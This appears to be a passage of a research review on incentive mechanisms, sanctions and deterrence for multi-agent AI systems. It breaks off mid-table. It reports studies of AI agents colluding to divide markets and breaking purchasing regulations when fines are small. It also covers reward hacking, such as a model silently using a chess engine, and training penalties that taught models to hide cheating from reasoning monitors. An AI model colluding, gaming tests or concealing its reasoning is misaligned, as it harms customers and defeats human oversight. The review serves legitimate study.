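The operator can also make extra names less useful. In a tied majority vote, one extra vote raises an option's chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule under which each vote of an option's lead adds only one percentage point to that chance. An extra name is then not worth getting if it costs more than one per cent of what the agent would gain from winning. However, an option 25 votes ahead still loses a quarter of the time.

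Another approach is to check only the identities that matter. In the auction with D, the operator could request proof of identity for the two winning names. D can provide it for only one, so the operator removes the other, leaving D with one $10 bid that either loses or wins a $2 slot for $10.

### Punishing agents that can change their names

A new name also lets an agent escape punishment. If the operator fines cheats $320 but a new account costs $5, a caught agent can abandon its account and lose only the $5 and whatever it left there. If it left nothing of value and audits catch one lie in ten, the fine deters only lies that gain the agent up to 50 cents. Requiring a deposit would help, as it does with agents too poor to pay a fine. The operator could also restrict new accounts until they have built up a good record, but this would restrict honest newcomers too.

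Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that identity is harder to define for AI agents. If a platform bans "Model A", the model's developer could change 1 per cent of its parameters and release it as "Model A.1". Nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a new agent.

Collusion can also reduce the chance of being caught. If two agents break a rule and each is the only witness to the other's offence, both do better by staying silent. Paying witnesses for honest reports becomes expensive when many of them collude. In simulations in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014), the cost of collusion-resistant payments grew exponentially once more than half of the population colluded. A scheme designed to resist a certain number of colluders could also fail against a smaller group.

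Copies of one AI model may not need an agreement to collude, because their shared training may lead them to the same strategy independently. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend mixing models from different developers. They cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which larger and more varied groups of language models colluded less.

### The race to confess

*Leniency* gives colluders a reason to betray one another by sparing the first to confess. Suppose two agents each gain $10 by colluding, the fine is $50, and the operator has a 10 per cent chance of catching them without a confession. If both stay silent, each expects to gain $5. Suppose also that the first to confess keeps its $10 and pays no fine, while the operator uses its evidence to convict the other. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what an agent gains on average.

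| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays silent** | 5 | −40 |
| **Agent confesses** | 10 | −15 |

Confessing is a dominant strategy, so leniency uses incentive design to make a system of punishment work. Agents that foresee the race to confess expect to lose $15 each and have no reason to collude. The operator achieves this without raising the fine or paying for more audits.

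Competition authorities rely heavily on leniency. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. One member, MAN, had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

Agents can still earn more by staying silent if they expect to collude for a long time. In the example, a confession brings $10 once, whereas three rounds of silence bring $15. Colluders may also recognise an agent that has confessed and exclude it from later deals. Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) that protects such an agent from retaliation. The platform promises extra revenue to the first agent that cuts its price, but only if the others punish it by cutting theirs. The platform pays nothing if the promise deters them from doing so.

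Overly large rewards for confession could lead agents to take turns colluding and confessing. In the example, the pair gains $20 and pays one $50 fine, so this would be profitable if the operator also paid a bounty of more than $30. False confessions are also a danger, as are any false reports against rivals.

Idowu and colleagues, whose analysis is conceptual, identify further obstacles with AI agents. An agent that has learned to collude by trial and error may have no internal representation of collusion, and so nothing to confess. Investigators of a human cartel can look for meetings and messages, but an AI system's collusion is very hard to trace to particular parameters or training episodes, which makes it unclear whether to sanction the agent, its developer or the firm that deployed it. Agents may also behave similarly because they share training data, not because they are coordinating.

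Even with perfect evidence, a monitor has to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation. Two agents that divide a market look much like two that divide a job according to their skills. A monitor that punishes every sign of coordination may discourage useful cooperation along with collusion.

### Sanctions in a two-firm market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested sanctions against collusion in a companion paper to *Institutional AI*. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products. In every round, each agent chose how much of each to make, and a product's price fell as total output rose. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and market shares, and kept notes from round to round. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

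Such firms can earn more by colluding, with each taking one product. In the earlier study on which the experiment was based (Lin and colleagues, 2024), the price was $100 minus half the total quantity, and each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, both products sell for about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price of $70, it earns $1,800.

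The experiment tested six pairs of models. Three pairs were two copies of the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three combined different models. The researchers ran each pair 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no rules against collusion. In the second, each agent's instructions prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that its decisions might be monitored, but nobody enforced the prohibition.

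The third condition added a monitor and sanctions. The monitor was an ordinary program, not a language model, and looked for four signs in the public record:

- firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time
- firms' outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominating a product
- a firm specialising in one product

The researchers set the thresholds in advance and chose them to produce few false alarms, accepting that the monitor would miss some early collusion.

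A second program could apply only the sanctions listed in a public rulebook, and it logged each one it applied. It first warned a suspected firm. If the signs continued, it fined the firm 35 per cent of its profit for the round, then 75 per cent and finally 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market for several rounds. A firm that improved for two consecutive rounds could receive a lower fine. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status and its rival's.

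The deterrence condition shows why the fines had to rise. On the earlier study's figures, colluding gains a firm about $356 a round. A 35 per cent fine takes $630 of its $1,800 profit, which deters collusion only if the monitor catches at least 56 per cent of collusive rounds. A 100 per cent fine deters it if the monitor catches 20 per cent.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing specialisation and market concentration with their levels under ordinary competition. A score of 4 meant severe collusion, such as specialisation more than 150 per cent above the competitive level.

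| | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Sanctions reduced the average score in all six configurations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini pairs colluded more with it than without it. These results are strong evidence that enforced sanctions can restrain AI agents that ignore a bare rule. The sanctions worked without requiring the agents to value fair competition, and the program never changed the agents' decisions. The researchers had tuned the sanctions in trial runs but fixed the rules before collecting these results.

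The results do not support the worry about copies of one model. Without rules, same-model pairs scored 2.98 on average and mixed pairs scored 3.22. Two firms are too few to show whether variety matters in larger groups.

The threat alone did not fully deter the agents from colluding. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also refused 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not shown signs of coordination for long enough.

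The notices may also explain part of the effect. They told firms under suspicion to "diversify across commodities", and no group received these notices without the fines. Instructions alone probably don't explain the effect, since the written prohibition also told firms not to specialise. But unlike the fixed prohibition, the notices responded to what each firm had just done.

The collusion score also used two of the signs that the monitor penalised, so firms could have lowered their scores by making both products while jointly holding back output to keep prices high. Profits were 16 per cent lower with sanctions than without rules, which suggests more competition, but fines also reduced profits. Specialisation is also not always harmful. Under ordinary competition in the earlier study's market, each firm makes some units for $50 that its rival could make for $40. Buyers gain about $444 per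 product from the lower price, but the firms lose about $356, so the net benefit is only about $89.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds, and that real markets have more firms, private information, and firms that enter and leave. Entry would be a particular problem for the sanctions, because a firm facing a 100 per cent fine could close and return under a new name with a clean record. The study's two firms kept the same identities throughout.

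## Do AI agents respond to incentives and penalties as the theory assumes?

Incentive compatibility and punishment both rely on agents recognising what is in their interest and acting on it. An auction that makes honesty the best move achieves little if bidders don't notice that it does, and a fine deters only agents that take it into account. In experiments, people and older language models often miss the advantage of honesty. More capable models bid almost perfectly in a standard auction, but the threat of a penalty has less predictable effects on AI agents.

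### Seeing that honesty is best

People often lie in strategy-proof mechanisms even though they gain nothing by it. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) gives the example of the program that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs. Ranking jobs honestly is, for all practical purposes, an applicant's best strategy, and the program advises it. Yet 17 per cent of those surveyed said they had submitted a false ranking.

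The form of a mechanism can make it easier or harder for people to recognise that honesty is their best strategy. A sealed second-price auction and a rising-price auction should have the same result, since the winner pays the second-highest value in both. In 1987 John Kagel and colleagues had people bid 30 times for a prize, with each bidder knowing what it was worth to them in cash. The final price equalled the second-highest value in 76 per cent of the rising-price auctions but in no more than 20 per cent of the sealed ones, where people were still making large mistakes after 30 rounds.

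Li explains the difference by the reasoning each auction requires. Suppose A values the processor slot at $10 and is considering a sealed bid of $11. Bidding $11 instead of $10 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $10 and $11, and A then wins at a loss. To see this, A has to go through the possible rival bids case by case. Otherwise the higher bid can look attractive, because it might win the slot very cheaply while an honest bid might lose and gain nothing.

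When the price is rising and has reached $6, the choice is much simpler. If A quits now, it gets nothing. If it stays and plans to quit at $10, at worst it gets nothing, and it might gain up to $4. Once the price passes $10, A can only lose by staying. A never has to consider what B and C might do.

Li formalised this idea in 2017. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where an agent could first depart from it, the best result of departing is no better than the worst result of keeping to it. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if honesty is obviously dominant for every agent. The rising-price auction meets this standard, but the sealed second-price auction does not.

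Agents can recognise that such a mechanism rewards honesty without knowing how the operator uses the other agents' moves. In an American auction that ended in 2017, the government offered television stations steadily falling prices to give up their broadcasting rights. Most stations could not have checked the complex calculations behind the offers, but each could see that it should keep accepting until the price fell below the value it placed on staying on air.

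This reduces the need to trust the operator's assurances, which are sometimes wrong. Li notes that the medical matching program once wrongly claimed that its procedure rewarded honesty, and that Google made the same mistake about its early advertising auctions.

Obvious strategy-proofness may not fully explain the advantage of rising prices. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) points out that a rising price also draws attention to a small, concrete comparison between leaving now and staying a little longer. It discusses an experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch in which some people made a sealed bid and then just watched a price rise. That format is no more obviously strategy-proof than an ordinary sealed bid, but it produced much of the improvement.

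### How language models bid and rank schools

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether simpler auction formats also help language models. Three copies of a model bid against one another for an item worth a random amount between $0 and $49 to each. In the rising-price version, the agents could not see when their rivals quit. The researchers chose four older models because these models could understand the task but still made mistakes.

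They also tested *deferred acceptance*, a method of assigning students to schools. Students rank the schools and apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, and this continues until no school rejects anyone. A rejection never harms a student's chances at the next school, so an honest ranking is a dominant strategy.

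The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's true value and what share of all school pairs each model ranked in the wrong order.

| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price | School pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 | 3% |

The rising price brought all four models closer to honest bidding. The averages understate the errors in sealed bidding because bids above and below the true value partly cancel out. Claude's sealed bids, for example, missed the true value by about $2, counting misses in either direction.

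*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people mostly bid too much in second-price auctions, while most of the language models that erred bid too little. The written plans that Zhu and colleagues collected suggest why the models bid too little. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to leave a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned to do this about equally often whether the winner had to pay the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

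For schools, Zhu and colleagues also tried an obviously strategy-proof version, which exists only for some sets of school priorities. Students answer one question at a time, such as whether a particular school is their favourite of those left. Claude answered 8.2 per cent of these questions wrongly, Gemma 1.4 per cent and the other two models none. A wrong answer is not comparable with a wrongly ordered pair, so the experiment cannot show whether this version reduces errors.

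### Prompts that help and prompts that hurt

An operator who cannot change a mechanism's format can still change how they explain its rules. Zhu and colleagues kept the sealed bids and full rankings but added various texts to the prompt. The table gives averages for the four models, with bid errors as absolute values.

| Added text | Bid error | School pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
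| Lists the possible outcomes | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| Says why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| Asks what others will do | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| Asks what others expect the agent to do | $3.87 | 9.1% |
| Tells the agent to dislike risk | $4.71 | 18.8% |

The most useful prompts stated facts about the rules. In the auction, the safety message explained that a bid determines whether the agent wins but not the price it pays. In school choice, it explained that a rejection only sends a student to their next choice.

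Prompts that encouraged more strategic thinking usually made performance worse. Asking students to consider where they would apply next if rejected raised the rate of ranking errors from 4.2 to 7.8 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such prompts give a model ideas for scheming without helping it see that scheming is pointless.

The results for bids are less certain than those for the choice of format. The two improvements narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the twenty prompts tested, and the increase from asking what others expect could be due to chance.

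An operator also cannot rely on an agent's explanation to judge whether a prompt has worked. Bids improved after agents received the safety message for auctions, but none of the 600 plans they wrote repeated its point. When another prompt asked agents to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans mentioning the worst case rose from 2 to 43 per cent, but the bids barely changed.

### More capable models

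Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In ordinary sealed second-price auctions, these models' bids missed the true value by an average of three cents, compared with $3.20 for the older models, so the helpful prompts had almost nothing to improve. A formal argument that honesty was dominant was the main basis for 55 per cent of GPT-5's plans, 43 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 36 per cent of GPT-5 mini's and 12 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but no more than 1.2 per cent of any older model's. Shah and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 mini bid almost exactly as theory predicts.

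A strategy-proof auction can work as its designer intends for models like these, even with sealed bids. But the second-price auction is a textbook example, and the models may do worse with rules they did not see in training. Some models made larger errors when the same auction was merely described differently. One version called the highest rival bid the "price to win" and said that a bidder who exceeded it would win and pay that price. With this wording, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 12 cents to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

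In many of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly worked out the best bid for the wrong kind of auction, one in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that bid is two-thirds of an agent's value. A model that reasons well from a misreading can make larger mistakes than one that guesses, so an operator that expects capable agents would benefit from testing its exact wording on them.

### When the payoff is wrong

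Skilled agents create a different problem if the designer has specified the payoff badly. Suppose an operator pays an agent to write a program and measures success with ten automatic tests. The agent could earn full pay with a useless program that recognises the ten test questions and prints stored answers. AI researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*, and a more capable agent may be better at it.

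A proof that honesty is an agent's best move takes the payoffs as given, so it does not protect against payoffs that reward cheating. If the agent is rewarded for passing tests, its best move is to pass them by any available method, including the cheating that the rules were meant to prevent.

It can be hard to tell such gaming from a reasonable reading of vague rules. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess as a test of its ability. In all 20 attempts, the model got its moves from a chess engine on the computer, winning 19 games and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final answer, which suggests that it had not simply misunderstood the task. But when Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, it never used the engine in five attempts, and it lost.

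Five attempts is a small sample, but the results suggest that clearer rules can sometimes remove the problem without any penalty. The written ban on collusion in the two-firm market did not have this effect. That ban conflicted with the agents' instruction to maximise profit, whereas Hoang's definition clarified the task.

Newer models may also cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

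### Penalties during training

A developer can try to train cheating out of a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. A penalty is a deduction from the score. It can work without the model knowing about it or fearing it, just as worker bees can refrain from laying eggs without understanding why laying them would be a waste of effort.

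A training penalty can only apply to behaviour that the scoring program detects. Suppose cheating adds 10 points to a model's score and the penalty is 20 points. The scoring program catches 90 per cent of cheating that the model describes in its written reasoning, but only 10 per cent of silent cheating, which the model does not describe. Described cheating then changes the score by 10 − 18 = −8 points on average, while silent cheating changes it by 10 − 2 = +8 points. Honest work adds no points, so training favours silent cheating. The penalty would have to exceed 100 points to discourage silent cheating too. Alternatively, the developer could fix the task so that neither kind of cheating earned points.

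Google produced this effect when it mistakenly based a penalty for taking shortcuts partly on the model's written reasoning during a training run, as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words about cheating became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

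This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model. But in a comparable run where the scoring program could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar result in 2025. They trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model continued to cheat but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Penalties in training can therefore teach a model either to behave honestly or to evade oversight.

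Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy keeps the reasoning useful as evidence but gives up one way to correct what the reasoning reveals.

### Penalties that an agent only reads about

When a platform fines a deployed agent's account, the agent's owner loses the money and the model's parameters usually stay the same. The fine can affect the agent's next decision only if the agent learns of it, still has a record of it when deciding, and treats the loss as a reason to act differently. The deterrence condition assumes all three.

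These requirements may explain some disappointing results. The AI merchants studied by Yang and colleagues barely changed their listings until they received a note that their last change was hurting sales. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that agents soon offended again after a sanction.

Fines that agents impose on one another may not help either. When language models played a common-pot game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), allowing punishment lowered their contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model, whereas it had raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens.

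*Law in Silico* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Its simulated crime rates fell as the legal punishments described to the model became more severe. But the model was simulating how people in a given country would behave, so it may have reproduced what it had learned about human deterrence. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to a threat against itself.

### When a fine becomes a price

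Even an agent that notices a fine may become less honest because of it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found this with people in 2000, when they studied ten Israeli day-care centres where some parents collected their children late, forcing staff to stay on. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late collections there roughly doubled, and stayed that high after the fine was dropped.

One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Another is that parents had feared a worse response, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine that lateness would cost them only a little money. Either could explain why the lateness continued after the fine was removed, because removing it would not necessarily restore the obligation or the fear.

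Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole later argued that this effect can occur when a financial incentive is weak, because the incentive can displace a person's own motivation to follow a norm. The effect is not universal, however, since the letters that threatened Danish taxpayers with an audit led them to declare more income.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested for the same effect in twelve language models, most of them openly available. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and was told to pay attention to cost. A state regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

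When the prompt said only that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models always obeyed, although an agent that cared only about money would break a rule that carried no penalty. When the prompt added that the fine was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely, seven of the models obeyed less often. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent and Gemma 4's from 100 to 48 per cent. The fine equalled the gain from breaking the rule, so it would deter a purely self-interested agent only if detection were certain, but it should not make any agent less willing to obey. With a $7,200 fine and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash again obeyed every time.

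Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, so small differences mean little, but the largest falls are far too big to be chance. The added text mentioned both a small fine and a low risk of detection, whereas a model might previously have assumed that violations had serious consequences. As with the parents, the fall could reflect this new information or a change in how the model treated the rule.

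The effect also depended on the model and the wording. When the prompt said "requires", five models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, obeyed every time, with or without the small fine. When the prompt said only that the state had enacted a regulation, Grok obeyed 60 per cent of the time without a stated fine and 8 per cent with the small one. Neither standard test scores nor developers' descriptions of their training methods predicted how well a model complied.

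News of actual punishment was much more effective than the small fine alone. When Grok also read that another company had been fined, its compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent. This fits the deterrence condition, since the news gives the agent reason to think it is more likely to be caught. But with the weaker wording and the small fine, every model's compliance fell to 9 per cent or less when the user mentioned a deadline.

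In 96 per cent of these violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning, and it usually explained why it was recommending the cheaper supplier anyway. An owner that checks each purchase could therefore easily catch most of them.

For models that treat a small fine as the price of cheating, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amount of the fine out of the prompt. Owners can do this for their own agents, but a platform that publishes its penalties cannot hide them from other people's agents. The platform has to make the expected fine larger than the gain from cheating, because a smaller one could lead to more cheating than stating no fine.

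## Which works better when both are tried on AI agents?

Most experiments with AI agents test one strategy at a time, but three studies from 2026 put agents in the same setting under several sets of rules. In all three, rules that rewarded or guaranteed cooperation did better than the threat of punishment. But most of these more successful rules made defection impossible, and the penalties they were compared with were often too small to deter a rational agent.

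### Four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four games in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does worse if all defect. The first was the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In the second, three agents could each put a point into a common pot, and each point contributed gave every player half a point. In the third, two agents each named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers matched, both agents earned that many points. Otherwise, the agent who named the lower number earned that number plus 2, and the other earned the lower number minus 2, so each agent had an incentive to undercut the other slightly. In the fourth, an investor could entrust extra money to a partner, who chose whether to share the proceeds.

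The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the less capable GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers instructed them to maximise their own points and tried every possible match-up.

Agents played each game with no added rules and with each of four ways of supporting cooperation. Under *repetition*, the same agents kept playing together, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Under *reputation*, partners changed every round, but agents could see what a new partner had recently done. Under *mediation*, agents could let a mediator choose their move. Under *contracts*, they could agree to payments that depended on each agent's action, which software collected automatically. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

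In the table, 0 is the score when everyone defects and 1 is the score when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

| Rules | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not tested |
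| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no added rules, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Contracts worked best because a good one makes cooperation dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two agents could agree that a defector pays the other 2 points. An agent then earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The payment equals the loss that defection causes the other agent, much like a payment in the VCG mechanism. It is also a fine that software always collects, so this contract fits both strategies.

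Delegating to a mediator is weakly dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, as explained earlier, but no mediator can make it weakly dominant in the investment game. If only the investor delegates, the mediator has to act without knowing whether the partner will share. Entrusting the extra money earns the investor 10 points if the partner shares and 0 if not, while holding it back earns 6 if the partner shares and 4 if not, so neither choice is best in both cases. Both agents delegating can still be a Nash equilibrium.

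Repetition and reputation are forms of deterrence, in which the penalty for defecting is that others defect later. In principle, the penalty was large enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator. Agents could see only three rounds back. If the partner defected for the next three rounds in response, the first defector would lose about 1.95 points on average, allowing for the chance that the game ended sooner.

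This threat worked poorly when partners changed. Models usually defected against agents that had just defected, but they were also less likely to cooperate with an agent that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A good reputation was therefore worth less than the theory assumes. Showing agents more of the history made the results slightly worse.

The effect of selection is encouraging for institutions with capable members. GPT-4o lowered the average under mediation because it often failed to delegate, sometimes after identifying delegation as its best move. As selection made weaker models like this rarer, mediation came to work as well as contracts, and repetition almost as well.

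Contracts could also shift points from one agent to another. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56 because it was sometimes too generous. These were also simple games in which software tracked every action. None of the rules involved audits that could miss a defection or an authority that imposed fines.

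### A marketplace with eight sets of rules

Ng and Shen did include courts and fines. In their simulated market, 18 copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made, and a unit was worth 3 points to an agent that needed it. Agents bartered with their neighbours, and an agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen instructed the agents to care only about their own point totals.

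The market ran for 200 rounds. After rounds 50, 100 and 150, the researchers added traders programmed to always defect. By the end there were 16 of these, nearly half the market. The scores below are the average points earned by honest agents.

| Rules | How they worked | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both traders delegated, software completed the exchange | 359 | 1,556 |
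| Choice of partners | Agents could drop neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Warning, fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then suspension | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | Agents could only talk | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that broke a contract paid the victim 6 points | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone saw each agent's trust score | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | Filing cost 1 point, the guilty paid 5 and victims received 3 | 206 | 852 |
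| Peer sanctions | An agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. The top and bottom of the table support this conclusion, but the regulator, which relied on punishment, also did better than the market that had no added rules. It also produced the most equal earnings of any system.

This is an unusual test of deterrence because the defectors were programmed, so no fine could change their behaviour. The three systems that did better than the market that had no added rules could all protect honest agents from a defector, whatever its motives. The mediator completed both sides of a trade, agents that chose their partners could stop trading with a defector, and the regulator could suspend it. The court and the peer sanctions could only take points away.

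Even so, the programmed defectors do not explain why the court and peer sanctions did so badly, because both systems were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any of these defectors arrived. In that period, the average agent under peer sanctions earned 129 fewer points than one with no added rules, and the gap was between 123 and 137 points in each later period. Ng and Shen suggest that each agent left punishment to the others and that the filing fee kept agents out of court. But if agents had ignored these systems, they should have earned about as much as agents without them. Agents under these systems may have wasted points punishing one another or become less willing to trade.

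The differences could also be due to chance, because the researchers ran each system only once. The regulator finished 79 points above the market that had no added rules, and contracts finished 79 points below it, but neither gap is large enough to rule out luck. Mediation's lead of 347 points is more convincing, but the setup favoured it. Delegation was free, and the instructions called it an agent's "strongest tool against defection". Agents delegated 58 per cent of trades.

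Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed defectors' messages with ones written by a language model instructed to sabotage the market. They tried six versions of the instructions. The most damaging version reduced honest agents' earnings by 13 per cent, to 1,350 points. Its saboteurs sent messages that mentioned a real trade and added a claim nobody could check about the trader's motives, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also made tempting offers that they never honoured. A mediator can guarantee a trade but can't make suspicious agents willing to trade, and between rounds 51 and 100 honest agents made 29 per cent fewer trades with each other than they had when facing the original defectors.

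The first version of the sabotage instructions had the opposite effect, and honest agents earned 14 per cent more than with the original defectors. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs gave the market extra activity. The difference may also reflect variation between runs. The agents chose the mediator's rules before any saboteurs joined, so the experiment did not test whether saboteurs could corrupt the rules.

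### Why contracts did well in one study and badly in the other

Contracts worked best in the four dilemmas, but in the marketplace they did slightly worse than adding no rules. One reason is that almost everyone in the dilemmas defected without a contract, so even a selfish agent had reason to sign. In the marketplace, agents remembered how each partner had behaved and completed thousands of trades without contracts. An agent with a reliable partner gained little by signing and risked a penalty.

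Contracts also took more work in the marketplace. In the dilemmas, one contract covered everything an agent could do, and one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the marketplace, each contract covered a single deal. One agent had to propose the contract, and its partner had to review and sign it before either delivered. The agents drew up 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 of them and left 725 unanswered. They broke 21 per cent of those that came due.

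The fixed penalty may have contributed. An agent that kept one promised unit saved at least the 1 point needed to make it, and could gain up to 3 points by swapping it for something it needed. A 6-point penalty was enough to deter that. But an agent that kept ten units saved at least 10 points and still lost only 6. In the dilemmas, agents could set payments that outweighed the gain from every kind of defection.

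Contracts reduced trading much more than they reduced earnings. Agents made only 22 per cent as many trades as in the market with no added rules but earned 93 per cent as much, so the average trade must have been worth considerably more.

Other experiments also suggest contracts become harder to use as situations become less predictable. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models wrote contracts that benefited both sides when chance played little part. In one highly random setting, only three of nine pairs of models managed this, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better than the models.

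The best rules can differ even between similar problems. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested seven models in simulated financial crises. In one, 15 depositors decided whether to withdraw their money from a bank that would fail if too many withdrew. Without added rules, the bank survived 23 per cent of the time. When depositors could form a coalition whose members promised not to withdraw, and software enforced the promise, the bank survived 74 per cent of the time.

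In another crisis, lenders decided in turn whether to demand repayment or extend a loan. An agreement organised by the borrower worked best, scoring 0.63 on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best, while coalitions scored 0.56. Fu and colleagues also let the bank or borrower pay agents for their promises. This worked better than having no system but was not the best option in any setting. Far fewer agents committed early than under the two unpaid systems, and early commitments mattered because each withdrawal gave others more reason to withdraw.

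### A town with one troublemaker

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared prevention with deterrence in four studies totalling 79 runs. Ten AI agents lived in a simulated town for two or three days, acting once an hour. They could work, talk, vote and propose laws, but also punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings. All ten used the same Grok model, because a Grok model had produced the most violent town in an earlier, similar simulation.

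Under prevention, software blocked all four crimes. Under deterrence, agents could commit the crimes, but victims and witnesses could report them, and a proven report led to an immediate penalty. In one version, proof depended on witnesses and succeeded about as often as the police do in New South Wales. In the other, every action left a digitally signed record, so a report of a real crime always succeeded.

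In the first study, signing every action made no clear difference unless something used the signatures. The table shows the main results of the next two studies, with five runs of each system. Agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime in the second study, but could report one from anywhere in the third.

| | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
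| **Study 2 (three days)** | | | | |
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Penalties, witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Penalties, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Study 3 (two days)** | | | | |
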